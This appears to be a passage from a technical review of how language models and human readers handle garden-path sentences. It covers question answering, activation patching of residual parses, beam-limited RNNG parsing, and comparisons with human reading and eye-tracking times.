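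A "yes" can come from plausibility rather than the abandoned parse. If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he is probably hunting the deer. To separate the two causes, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compared garden-path sentences with reordered versions such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". People answered only 37.0% of the misreading questions correctly, averaged over both orders. For sentences with a plausible object, like the deer, the further drop in accuracy from the garden-path order was not statistically significant. Order mattered much more with verbs like "washed" in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", where the correct reading is that the boy washed himself.

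Models showed broadly the same pattern, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. A paraphrasing task gave clearer evidence of a structural error. Models had to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all did this correctly for more than 90% of the reordered sentences, and all did worse on the garden-path versions. Both versions describe the same events, so plausibility alone can't explain the difference.

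Some models do much better if they write out reasoning before they answer, but many do worse. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), GPT-5 answered 32% of the questions about garden-path sentences correctly at low reasoning effort and 87% at high effort. But of the nine Qwen and DeepSeek models in the comparison, seven did worse with reasoning switched on, and none gained more than 2 percentage points. On sentences that are hard for other reasons, such as several nested clauses, GPT-5 did well even at low effort. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant conjecture that those sentences strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. GPT-5's gain shows that it could still recover the correct reading from the text, but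 it isn't evidence that the model revised its parse while reading, because the reasoning adds new words with new states.

A ruled-out parse can also affect how the same sentence continues. After "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill", the continuation should make "the bill" the subject of the clause that reports what the householder said. Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, sampled 50 completions of each of 30 such openings from five model families, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2. Larger models more often produced continuations like "in two weeks", which make "the bill" the object of "pay" and leave the sentence missing a verb.

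Larger models may keep the old parse because they treat the later word as a typing error. Cao and Schuler also tried "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical continuation, and larger models were again more likely to continue as if the extra "that" weren't there. If a model assigns a stray word a higher probability than the intended structure, it can keep the old parse for that reason, so its failure to switch is little evidence about whether it can.

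### Answering questions without the parsing features

Hanna and Mueller looked for the features behind such answers. They say a model repairs its parse if, from the disambiguating word on, it relies on features it has already computed for a particular reading, such as an object detector at "bill". It reanalyses if it relies only on features neutral between the readings, such as word detectors, from which it may compute new syntactic features.

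They wrote two questions for each sentence, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, so a model that always gives the same answer, as Pythia-70m did, scores 50%. Gemma-2-2b scored 83.3% on NP/S sentences (roughly 40 of 48 correct) and 70.9% on NP/Z sentences (roughly 34 of 48). The lower score is about what Gemma achieves on BoolQ (70.7%), a standard set of yes/no questions about ordinary passages, so it isn't clear how many of the errors are due to garden paths.

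Hanna and Mueller repeated their feature search on the questions, scoring each feature by its effect on the difference between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They compared the resulting circuits with those that had predicted the next word in the ambiguous openings, measuring overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number in at least one of the two circuits. The overlap was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. Many of the top features simply promoted "Yes" or "No". Some of the "Yes" features were active on phrases like "Certainly" and "Of course".

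Removing the ten strongest features for either reading changed accuracy by at most one question within the construction the features came from. Removing features from the MV/RR circuit had a larger effect on NP/Z questions. As expected, accuracy rose to 79.2% without the features that favour the garden path and fell to 60.4% without those that favour the other reading. But each change amounts to only four or five answers, and the features came from a different construction.

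Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma doesn't repair its parse, since it doesn't reuse the old syntactic features. They find its behaviour closer to reanalysis, but different from human reanalysis because the new features aren't syntactic. They don't rule out that their method missed a reanalysis circuit.

A subject detector at "bill" should favour "yes" when the question is whether the bill did something, and "no" when the question is whether the politician signed it. If the search averaged over both questions, these effects would partly cancel, lowering the detector's score, while a feature that always promotes "yes" would keep its full score. The result is therefore better evidence about what dominates Gemma's answers than about what happened to its parse at the disambiguating word.

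### What the next sentence inherits

Ding measured how the abandoned parse affected a new sentence instead of asking about the old one. The method comes from a 2006 experiment by van Gompel and colleagues. People read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". Participants gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions, compared with 29.1% when the first sentence had a comma. The object reading still made object structures more likely after it had been ruled out.

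Ding tested 24 open-weight models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, with 22 of them in every version of this experiment. The main measure is how strongly the model prefers an object in the new sentence:

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

The two strings contain the same words. Only the position of the comma shows whether "the baby" is the object of "washed" or the start of a new clause.

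A direct comparison of *L* after the garden path and after its comma version would be misleading. A model that has just seen a writer leave out a comma may expect the writer to do it again, and would then give a low probability to "washed, the baby" without any help from an abandoned parse. Ding therefore added a pair of control sentences with a verb that can't take an object. The values of *L* here are invented:

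| First sentence | What it contains | *L* in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | abandoned object reading | −0.2 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | no object reading | −1.6 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | missing comma, no object reading | −1.1 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | no object reading | −1.8 |
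| While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | real object | 0.0 |

Leaving out the comma raises *L* by 1.4 after "hunted" and by 0.7 after "slept". The second figure can't come from an object reading, so subtracting it removes the effect of punctuation:

$$A = (-0.2 + 1.6) - (-1.1 + 1.8) = 1.4 - 0.7 = 0.7$$

The subtraction also removes any general effect of the verb, because each verb appears both with and without a comma. Replacing the first row with the last in the subtraction gives the effect of a real object, 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. In this example, the abandoned object has 78% of the effect of a real one (0.7/0.9).

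Ding calls *A* the residue of the abandoned analysis. On the main set of 93 groups of sentences, it averaged 0.72 nats, or 76% of the effect of a real object. A residue of that size about doubles the odds of attaching the new noun as an object. The residue was positive in all 22 models and clearly above zero in all but Pythia-160M. Repeated vocabulary can't explain it, because no content word appeared in both the first sentence and the new one. On 48 further groups that Ding held back until the methods were settled, the residue was again positive in every model but smaller, with a median of 0.36 nats.

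The effect also appeared in text the models wrote themselves. When 12 models continued fragments like "While the nurse washed", the same contrast increased the share of completions with an object by 5.0 percentage points. The effect was only 0.03 nats after NP/S garden paths, but even a real object in an NP/S sentence had little effect on these targets.

### Pronouns and passives

The control with "slept" doesn't rule out that a model learns that this writer omits commas only after verbs that can take an object. To test this, Ding used "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", in which the comma is missing but "they" can't be an object. The garden-path sentence still had the larger effect, by 0.47 nats on average, about two thirds of the original residue. Ding attributes the other third to the object the model predicted after "hunted", before "they" appeared. The comma habit could also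 contribute to that third.

The string "hunted the deer" may also be enough by itself to leave a residue, even when the grammar excludes an object reading. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the verb is passive, so "the deer" can't be its object. The median effect was only 12% of the garden-path residue, but it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In these models, part of the residue may be a local association between a verb and the noun after it, which never belonged to a possible parse of the whole sentence.

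### Replacing the states of "the deer"

To find which words carry the residue, Ding used activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one input with those from another and measures what changes. It works like this for the deer sentence:

1. The model reads the version with a comma, in which "the deer" is a subject from the start, and Ding saves the states of "the deer" at every layer.
2. The model reads the garden-path version with the saved states in place of its own, and recomputes the states of "ran into the woods".
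3. The new sentence about the nurse then reads a mixture. In one condition, only "the deer" has its replaced states. In another, "the deer" keeps its original states and only "ran into the woods" has the recomputed ones.
4. Ding calculates the residue again and divides it by the original. A value of 1 means that the replacement made no difference, and 0 means that it removed the whole effect.

The "slept" sentences get the same treatment, which allows the contrast to subtract what the saved states reveal about the comma.

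| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | After replacing "ran into the woods" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| Pooled over nine models | 0.37 | 1.01 |

Most of the residue in the new sentence evidently comes from the old states of "the deer", even though the states of "ran into the woods" are more recent and reflect the correct reading. In the two largest models, replacing the states of "the deer" removes almost all of the residue, although the uncertainty is wide (for Llama-3.1-70B, the 95% interval runs from −0.36 to 0.22). Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" nearly doubles the residue in those models, so the original states must have been weakening the object reading.

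Two checks make this result more convincing than those of most state edits. In one, the replacement states came from the sentence with "slept" and no comma, so they couldn't carry information about a comma. Only 4 to 47% of the residue remained in the seven models tested. In the other, the states came from the same garden-path opening preceded by "It was a quiet morning." These states also encode "the deer" as an object, and 70 to 111% of the residue remained. Inserting states from another sentence therefore has a limited effect by itself, and most of the reduction depends on which reading the states encode.

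The effect of replacing the noun's states also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing them only in the upper half of the network did not reduce the residue at all, so the object reading must pass to the new sentence in the lower and middle layers.

### Moving the states along one direction

Whole hidden states contain much more than a grammatical role. To isolate the role, Ding used the difference between object and subject nouns, which the linear probe had detected with 96 to 99% accuracy. In the same seven models, Ding shifted the states of "the deer" in the middle half of the layers along a single direction, from the average object noun toward the average subject noun.

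After the shift, 0.50 to 0.92 of the residue remained, depending on the model. After random shifts of the same length, 0.42 to 0.83 remained. The role direction did better than random directions in only three of the seven models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B. A direction based on subject nouns after a comma did better than random directions in all seven, but it also separates sentences with and without commas, so it can't isolate the role.

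Arora and colleagues succeeded much more clearly in Pythia models, where directions from linear probes and from differences between average states both had far larger effects than random directions. But their random interventions made only small changes, while Ding's random shifts were as long as the real shift. A long shift in any direction can disturb a state enough to erase some of the information the model uses when it processes later words.

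Ding's figures also show why the missing random control matters for the gradient edits on GPT-2. General damage can easily shrink a residue, but it is less likely to make the matching ending more probable after edits in both directions.

The models seem to use the distinction that Ding's probe detects, since replacing the whole states has a large effect, but the single direction captures only part of it. Ding concludes that the abandoned reading is spread over more than one direction. Tucker and colleagues designed dropout probes for this kind of case.

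The comparison with whole-state replacement also somewhat understates the effect of the role direction, because the shift along that direction skipped the lowest quarter of the layers. When Ding started whole-state replacement a quarter of the way up Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.51 of the residue remained, compared with 0.28 when it covered every layer. Some of what the single direction missed was probably in those early layers.

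### An opposite effect from the correct reading

The model also learns something from how the garden-path sentence resolves. A reader who has just met one garden path may be readier for the next, and Ding tested for this with a second measure, the surprisal of "cried" after "While the nurse washed the baby". The surprisal should be lower if the model has adapted to sentences in which the noun turns out to be a subject, and higher if it still favors reading the noun as an object.

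The same contrast applied to this surprisal averaged only 0.05 nats, and was significantly positive in five models and significantly negative in four. Ding argues that two effects cancel, and supports this with two properties of the first sentence. In all 22 models, the more strongly the model expected an object after "hunted", the larger the residue was on both measures. In 21 of them, the more surprising "ran" was without the comma than with it, the smaller the residue was on the surprisal measure.

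These correlations are across sentences that differ in many ways, so Ding kept "While the man hunted the deer" fixed and varied only the words after it, which leaves the states of "the deer" unchanged. More surprising continuations again reduced the surprisal residue in the three models that had shown the correlation across sentences, and made no clear difference in two models that had not. The object reading was equally strong in every version, so the change in residue must come from how the sentence resolved it.

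Patching points to the same division. Replacing the states at "ran into the woods" with states computed after a subject noun, which removes the surprise, raised the surprisal residue by 0.22 to 2.00 nats. Replacing the states at "the deer" lowered it by 0.26 to 1.11 nats. The abandoned reading and the adaptation thus depend mainly on different words in the same sentence, and an experiment that measures only their sum can miss both.

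The human experiment compared only the garden-path and comma versions, and in models that comparison often shows the reverse of the expected effect. Llama-3.1-70B produced 17.6 percentage points fewer completions with an object after a garden-path sentence than after the comma version. This happens because models imitate the preceding text. Up to 29% of completions were new garden-path sentences without a comma, which count as having no object. Once Ding excluded them, all 12 models produced more completions with an object after the garden-path version, by a median of 10 percentage points. People had completed the fragments aloud, so punctuation couldn't affect their answers in this way.

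### "Yes" answers and the residue

A model's "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" seems to have a different cause from its preference for an object in the next sentence. Ding tested this on the sentences from Christianson et al., using the ten models that could answer questions about unambiguous versions correctly. The models said "yes" much more often after the garden path than after its comma version, especially when the ambiguous stretch was longer. But the sentences that produced more "yes" answers did not tend to have a larger residue, with correlations ranging from −0.30 to 0.15.

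Measurement noise can't easily explain this, since both tasks gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half (reliabilities of 0.77 to 0.98). The two tasks depend on different things. An answer can reflect what men and deer usually do, the wording of the question, and a general tendency to agree. A plausible story about hunting makes "yes" more likely, but has no obvious bearing on whether a nurse washes a baby.

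Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma's answers hardly use its parsing features. This is compatible with Ding's finding, because the old syntactic information can remain available and affect the structure of the next sentence even when the answer to a question relies mostly on other information. So a model that learns to answer such questions correctly may still have the abandoned parse.

### Predictions that failed

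Ding recorded predictions before collecting the data for each confirmatory experiment, and several did not hold:

| Prediction | Models in which it held |
| --- | --- |
| Object expectation predicts the surprisal residue on held-out sentences | 6 of 15 |
| Surprise at the disambiguating word predicts it there too | 9 of 15 |
| Both relations extend to NP/S sentences | 1 of 5 and 0 of 4 |
| In MV/RR sentences, surprise predicts the residue | 6 of 9 |
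| In MV/RR sentences, expectation predicts the residue | 0 of 8 |
| Replacing the noun's states leaves at most half the residue, and less than replacing the main clause | 7 of 9 |
| A preceding context can strengthen the expected object in over 70% of sentence groups | 0 of 11 |

The last failure matters most for the causal argument. Ding tried to strengthen the object reading directly with sentences such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn." The expectation of an object rose on average, but in only 48 to 64% of the groups, so the experiment couldn't test whether a stronger reading leaves a larger residue. The causal evidence comes from patching nine models and shifting states in seven. The failures on new sentences weaken the account of what determines the size of the two effects more than they weaken the evidence for the residue, which appeared in all three sets of NP/Z sentences.

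Ding also acknowledges defining the main contrast after seeing results from the first two models. The replication on held-out sentences reduces this concern, but the smaller effect there suggests that 0.72 nats is not typical of NP/Z sentences in general. The study covers only English, and it uses only open-weight models because patching requires access to hidden states.

### Does persistence mean two parses at once?

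After "ran", a model's context contains information about both readings, with the object reading in the states of "the deer" and the subject reading in the states that follow. In a loose sense, the model then has two parses. But a strictly serial parser would look the same if it kept a record of every step and sometimes used earlier entries. A transformer keeps all its earlier states whether or not it ever compared two analyses.

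The residue also doesn't show what the model represented before "ran". The states of "the deer" might have held only the object reading, or the object reading with a weight of .95 and the subject reading with .05. The 76% figure can't distinguish these cases, and it is not the weight of the object reading. It compares a garden-path sentence with one that has a real object. The states of "the deer" are identical in both sentences, so any uncertainty in them affects both sides of the comparison.

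Persistence isn't specific to syntax, either. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then the words "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of the models, the log-probability of the overridden day relative to the correct one was 0.6 to 2.3 nats higher than in a control where Thursday was the day of a different event. This result gives no reason to think the models had been considering both days in parallel before the correction.

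The old value often reached the answer by a different route than in garden paths. In six models, the effect remained when Ding stopped the final words from attending to the original statement, but disappeared when no later word could attend to it. In those models, the old value must have passed through the words in between, including the correction. In the other three, including Llama-3.1-70B, blocking only the final words' access halved or removed the effect, so it depended at least partly on direct access to the original statement, much as the sentence about the nurse depends directly on the old states of "the deer".

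## Setting the number of parses by hand and comparing with human readers

Timkey and colleagues used recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs) because an RNNG's parses are explicit objects that a search procedure can count and discard. Researchers can't limit GPT-2 to two parses, because it has no list of parses to shorten. It was trained on words alone, so whatever it represents about structure is spread through its hidden states.

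### How an RNNG predicts a word

Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, designed the model to generate a sentence and its tree together. The trees consist of labelled phrases instead of arcs between words, and three actions build them:

- **NT(X)** opens a phrase of type X, such as a noun phrase (NP) or a verb phrase (VP).
- **GEN** produces the next word, as in the arc-standard parser.
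- **REDUCE** closes the most recently opened phrase and merges its parts into one item with a single vector.

Before each action, the network combines information about the stack, the words so far and the past actions, then assigns a probability to every possible action. If the action is GEN, the network also assigns a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen actions and words gives the joint probability of the words and the tree.

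In the NP/S sentence "The girl found the lamb remained calm", the two readings separate right after "found". An unclosed bracket marks a phrase that is still open, and the labels are simplified:

| | Object reading | Subject reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrases opened before "the" | NP | S, then NP |
| Stack after "the lamb" | (S (NP The girl) (VP found (NP the lamb) | (S (NP The girl) (VP found (S (NP the lamb) |
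| Place for "remained" | none that is grammatical | a new VP |

This is top-down parsing, which opens a phrase before generating its first word. Timkey and colleagues also trained left-corner versions, which open a phrase only after generating its first part. They left out bottom-up parsing because its partial parses don't distinguish the two readings of an NP/S or MV/RR sentence before the disambiguating word. The bottom-up arc-standard parser caused a similar problem for the action probes.

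An RNNG computes the probability of each action from its weights, not from a list of grammatical rules, so it gives "remained" some probability even on the object reading.

### Keeping the k best parses

To predict a word, an RNNG should average over every parse of the words so far, but there are too many to list. The inside-outside algorithm can't help, because it needs phrases that expand independently, and each action of an RNNG depends on everything before it. Timkey and colleagues therefore kept only the *k* most probable parses after each word. If *B*<sub>k</sub> is that set, the prediction is essentially

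$$P_k(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{\sum_{s \in B_k} P(w \mid s, \text{prefix}) \, P(s, \text{prefix})}{\sum_{s \in B_k} P(s, \text{prefix})}$$

The number *k* is the beam width. A width of 1 gives a serial parser, and a very large width approximates a fully parallel one.

The search compares parses only when they have reached the same word, as did the search Eisape and colleagues used with their probes. *Effective Inference for Generative Neural Parsing* (2017) explains why a generative parser needs this. Producing a particular word lowers a parse's probability far more than opening a phrase does, so without this restriction, parses that put off the next word would displace those that had already produced it. The faster implementation in *Effective Batching for Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2021) made wide beams practical. An older implementation had become prohibitively slow at a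 beam width of 50.

Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, use numbers that show why the width should matter. The preferred parse has a weight of .8 and the correct one .2. The disambiguating word has a probability of .004 on the preferred parse and .5 on the correct one:

| Parses kept | Probability of the word | Surprisal in bits |
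| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | .8 × .004 + .2 × .5 = .103 | 3.3 |
| Only the preferred one | .004 | 8.0 |
| Only the correct one, as in an unambiguous control | .5 | 1.0 |

Dropping the correct parse increases the garden-path effect from 2.3 bits to 7.0, the maximum possible with these two parses. The word's probability is a weighted average over the parses, so it can't fall below its probability under the wrong one. The maximum effect therefore depends on how improbable the word is under the wrong parse.

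Particle filters draw a fixed number of parses at random according to their weights. Maina-Kilaas and Levy proved that drawing fewer parses raises a word's average surprisal but leaves its average probability unchanged. With a single draw in the example, the surprisal is 8.0 bits 80% of the time and 1.0 bit otherwise. The average surprisal is 6.6 bits, twice the fully parallel value, although the average probability is still .103.

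Particle filters usually redraw their parses after every word, and each redraw can lose an unlikely parse by chance. The garden-path effect should therefore grow with the length of the ambiguous stretch, and Maina-Kilaas and Levy expect it to grow at least as strongly with beam search. In their separate study of human readers, the effect did not reliably increase with length, which is evidence against models that regularly discard parses.

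### Eight milliseconds against three hundred

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) recorded the reading times of 2,000 people for *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. Participants pressed a key to reveal each word, while dashes hid the rest of the sentence. The benchmark has 24 sets of garden-path sentences. In each set, the sentences for all three ambiguities share the disambiguating word and the two words after it, such as "remained relatively calm".

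Participants also read ordinary sentences, from which Huang and colleagues estimated that each bit of GPT-2 surprisal slows a reader by roughly 2 milliseconds. If surprisal fully explains reading difficulty, the same rate should apply to garden-path sentences.

In MV/RR sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the ambiguity raises GPT-2's surprisal by about 4 bits over the last three words. At 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, but readers slowed down by more than 300. A 300-millisecond slowdown would require an extra 150 bits, making the three words about 10<sup>45</sup> times less probable.

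One possible explanation that would preserve surprisal theory is that GPT-2 still gives the correct parse some weight when "remained" arrives, while people have already dropped it because they can keep fewer parses in memory. Timkey and colleagues call this the parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis.

### Twenty grammars and twelve beam widths

To test it, they trained 20 RNNGs, five for each combination of two parsing strategies and two text collections, of 42 million and 100 million words. An automatic parser supplied the training trees. On the Penn Treebank, the left-corner grammars trained on the larger collection scored .923 for finding the right phrases, where 1 is perfect. The automatic parser scores .95, so these grammars parse well.

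They then computed surprisal at 12 beam widths from 1 to 1,000. Garden-path effects were largest at widths between 2 and 10 and shrank towards a stable value as the beam widened, broadly as the hypothesis predicts. The exception was a width of 1, which gave the smallest effects. With only one parse, the search chose so poorly that even the unambiguous sentences had bad parses, so the disambiguating word was about equally surprising in both versions.

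Several parses in a beam can share the same reading, so beam width doesn't measure the number of readings. For example, two parses of "The girl fed the lamb" can both treat "fed" as the main verb and differ only in whether a prepositional phrase will follow "the lamb". Even a beam of 1,000 parses often contained none with the correct reading. Timkey and colleagues therefore added two conditions in which they controlled the readings directly.

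In the forced garden-path condition, they ran the search with 1,000 parses, removed every parse with the correct reading, and computed surprisal from the rest. In the fully parallel condition, they made sure the correct reading was present. For "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation", they replaced "sent" with the unambiguous "given", ran the search, put "sent" back into the resulting parses, and added them to the ordinary beam.

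The forced condition gave larger effects than the fully parallel one, but the predicted slowdowns in both conditions, and at every beam width, were orders of magnitude smaller than those of human readers.

The forced condition is decisive because it removes the correct reading completely. With an ordinary narrow beam, the correct reading might survive in some sentences, and a different search method might discard it sooner. But a search method can change only which parses remain and how much weight each has, not the probability of "remained" given a particular parse. A single wrong parse could make the word less probable than the average over all the wrong parses does, so the forced condition does not set a strict limit on how improbable the word can be, but this is unlikely to close such a large gap.

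The predicted effect is smaller than the human slowdown because the grammars give "remained" far too much probability on the wrong reading, where the word is ungrammatical. Errors in the automatically parsed training trees may contribute, since they put words in structures where they don't belong.

Reading times for ordinary sentences are another problem for the hypothesis. Surprisal predicted those times better as the beam widened, with little improvement beyond about 25 parses. If people had one fixed limit, the width that best predicted ordinary reading should also have given the largest garden-path effects, but it didn't.

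### Moving on or looking back

Participants in Huang and colleagues' experiment couldn't look back at earlier words, so every kind of difficulty showed up only as a delay before the next key press. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these kinds by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read whole sentences. The researchers compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, including some from RNNGs that kept between 1 and 1,000 parses.

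The table gives the extra difficulty at the disambiguating word, averaged over the three ambiguities:

| Measure | Readers | Prediction closest to the readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the word, when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Increase in how often the eyes moved back | 92% | 8% (Pythia) |
| Time before passing the word, when the eyes moved back | 313 ms | 29 ms (RNNG) |

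Surprisal comes close to explaining the delay when readers move on, but explains little of the rereading. Changing the number of parses did not affect this pattern, and larger language models predicted smaller effects.

A different conversion from bits to milliseconds wouldn't solve the problem, because reading times differed even when surprisal was similar. When a word had a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back took 802 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden paths.

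Timkey, Huang and colleagues suggest that rereading reflects a separate process of revising the structure. The good fit for forward movements is harder to interpret, because readers who happened to have the correct parse, or who didn't notice the problem, would be more likely to move on. A small average delay among readers who moved on is therefore compatible with both serial parsing and a parallel parser that adjusts its weights.

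### Training GPT-2 on human reading times

The failure of many language models doesn't prove that every possible model must fail. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, produced one that comes much closer by training GPT-2 on the reading times themselves. They used the sentences from Huang and colleagues' benchmark and minimised

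$$\text{average}\left[(\text{actual time} - \text{predicted time})^2\right] + \lambda \lVert \beta - \beta_0 \rVert^2$$

A regression predicts reading time from surprisal, word length and a few other properties of each word. Its coefficients, β, convert these properties into milliseconds. Yoshida and colleagues estimated β from words outside the region where the ambiguity is resolved, then adjusted GPT-2's weights so that the same coefficients would also predict reading times inside it.

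The second term keeps β close to its original value, β<sub>0</sub>. In early trials without it, GPT-2 lowered the surprisal of other words, which made each bit correspond to more milliseconds and inflated the predicted effect.

They trained the model 23 times, each time holding out one sentence pair per construction for testing. The training sentences shared neither the ambiguous verbs nor the words in the disambiguating region with the test pairs. The smallest GPT-2 gave the best results, measured as a share of the human slowdown at the word after the disambiguating one:

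| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

The model also ranked the three constructions in the same order as human readers, which it had not done before. Its surprisals predicted reading times better in three collections of ordinary text, and its score on BLiMP, the test of grammatical preferences, fell only from .82 to .80.

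But it became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on one collection of stories rose from 53 to 80, so the average word became about 0.6 bits more surprising. Training on text alone would discourage such a change, which may be why ordinary language models don't have human-sized effects.

Training the model on MV/RR sentences alone also improved its predictions for the other constructions. The predicted slowdown rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for NP/S sentences and from 18.1 to 48.9 milliseconds for NP/Z sentences. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something general about garden paths.

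The model may have learned a pattern of words instead. "Fed the lamb remained", "found the lamb remained" and "attacked the lamb remained" all have a verb, a noun phrase and another verb in a row. A model could learn to give the second verb a low probability in such sequences without changing any parse. The improvement on ordinary text makes a very narrow trick less likely, but doesn't rule out this explanation.

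Yoshida and colleagues also checked whether their method could reproduce any reading difficulty. Readers take longer at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", a difference usually attributed to memory. Training captured at most 22% of this effect and mostly worsened predictions for ordinary text. The comparison isn't quite even, because they left the surprisal of preceding words out of this regression.

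The trained model is a counterexample to the claim that a neural language model can't produce garden-path effects close to human size through surprisal. It doesn't show that people's expectations resemble those of the model, which learned from the same slowdowns that surprisal theory is supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues point out that if researchers can train a model however they like, surprisal theory may be impossible to refute. They suggest restricting how the probabilities are learned, or requiring evidence that people represent the competing parses.

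Yoshida and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the forced garden-path condition, because they changed the probabilities, whereas Timkey and colleagues kept the grammars' probabilities and changed which parses counted. GPT-2 could have made "remained" more surprising by giving the correct reading less weight, by making the word less probable on the wrong reading, or by learning a pattern that involves no parse. Yoshida and colleagues didn't examine the model's internal mechanisms, so we don't know which of these happened.

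### Measuring the change in belief over trees

Zhou and colleagues replaced surprisal with a measure of how much a word changes the probabilities of possible trees. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability of tree *t* before the word, and *p*(*t*) its probability afterwards. The syntactic belief update is the Rényi divergence between them:

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_t p(t) \left(\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

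Higher values of α give more weight to changes among the most probable trees. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

For example, suppose a word lowers the probability of the object reading from .95 to .30 and raises that of the subject reading from .05 to .70. The update approaches 2.17 bits as α approaches 1, and is 3.31 bits when α is 2. If the word leaves both probabilities unchanged, the update is zero for any α, however rare the word is.

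Surprisal differs from the belief update mainly because it also reflects the choice of word. "The dog chased the table" has a more surprising ending than "The dog chased the cat", but both endings have about the same effect on the tree. As α approaches 1, surprisal equals the belief update plus the surprise that remains at the word given the new tree probabilities, so the update can't exceed the surprisal from the same model.

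To compute the probabilities, Zhou and colleagues trained a dependency parser that takes as input the words so far and a mask for each word still to come. The masks reveal the length of the sentence, as dashes did in the human experiment. The parser covers all possible dependency trees, including those with crossing arcs, and an algebraic method sums over them without listing them.

They compared the belief update with the reading times in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Of the measures in their main analysis, only the belief update reproduced the human order of difficulty, with NP/S easiest, NP/Z in the middle and MV/RR hardest. Surprisal predicted about the same difficulty for MV/RR as for NP/S. But the belief update underestimated the slowdowns, especially when its conversion to milliseconds was based on ordinary sentences. It also did no better than the other measures at predicting which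 sentences of the same type were harder.

In a preliminary analysis, Zhou and colleagues gave the parser the correct structure after the disambiguating word, and the predicted slowdowns for NP/S and MV/RR came close to the human ones. They suggest that the parser's errors cause part of the shortfall. However, this analysis estimated the conversion to milliseconds from the garden-path sentences themselves, so it doesn't show that the measure could predict the size of the slowdowns from ordinary reading.

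Higher values of α fitted the human data better, and Zhou and colleagues mention limited parallelism as one possible reason. If people don't keep unlikely parses, changes among those parses shouldn't affect reading times. But a reader could keep many parses and have trouble only when the leading one changes, so the better fit is weak evidence about how many parses people keep.

### What the size of the effect says about GPT-2

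Keeping several parses may not be the reason GPT-2's garden-path effects are small. In the forced condition, the RNNG's predictions used only the wrong reading, and its effects were still far too small. GPT-2's small effects could have the same cause.

Beam width is also a setting of the search, so it can't be found in the network's weights. Timkey and colleagues used each trained grammar at all 12 widths, changing only the search around it. GPT-2 has no such search, so anything that limits its parses must be part of its own computation. None of these studies probed or edited GPT-2's hidden states during a garden-path sentence.

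The mismatch with human readers therefore doesn't weaken the evidence that hidden states carry information about parses. GPT-2 could represent "the lamb" as an object, use that information to predict the next word, and still assign "remained" a much higher probability than a person would.
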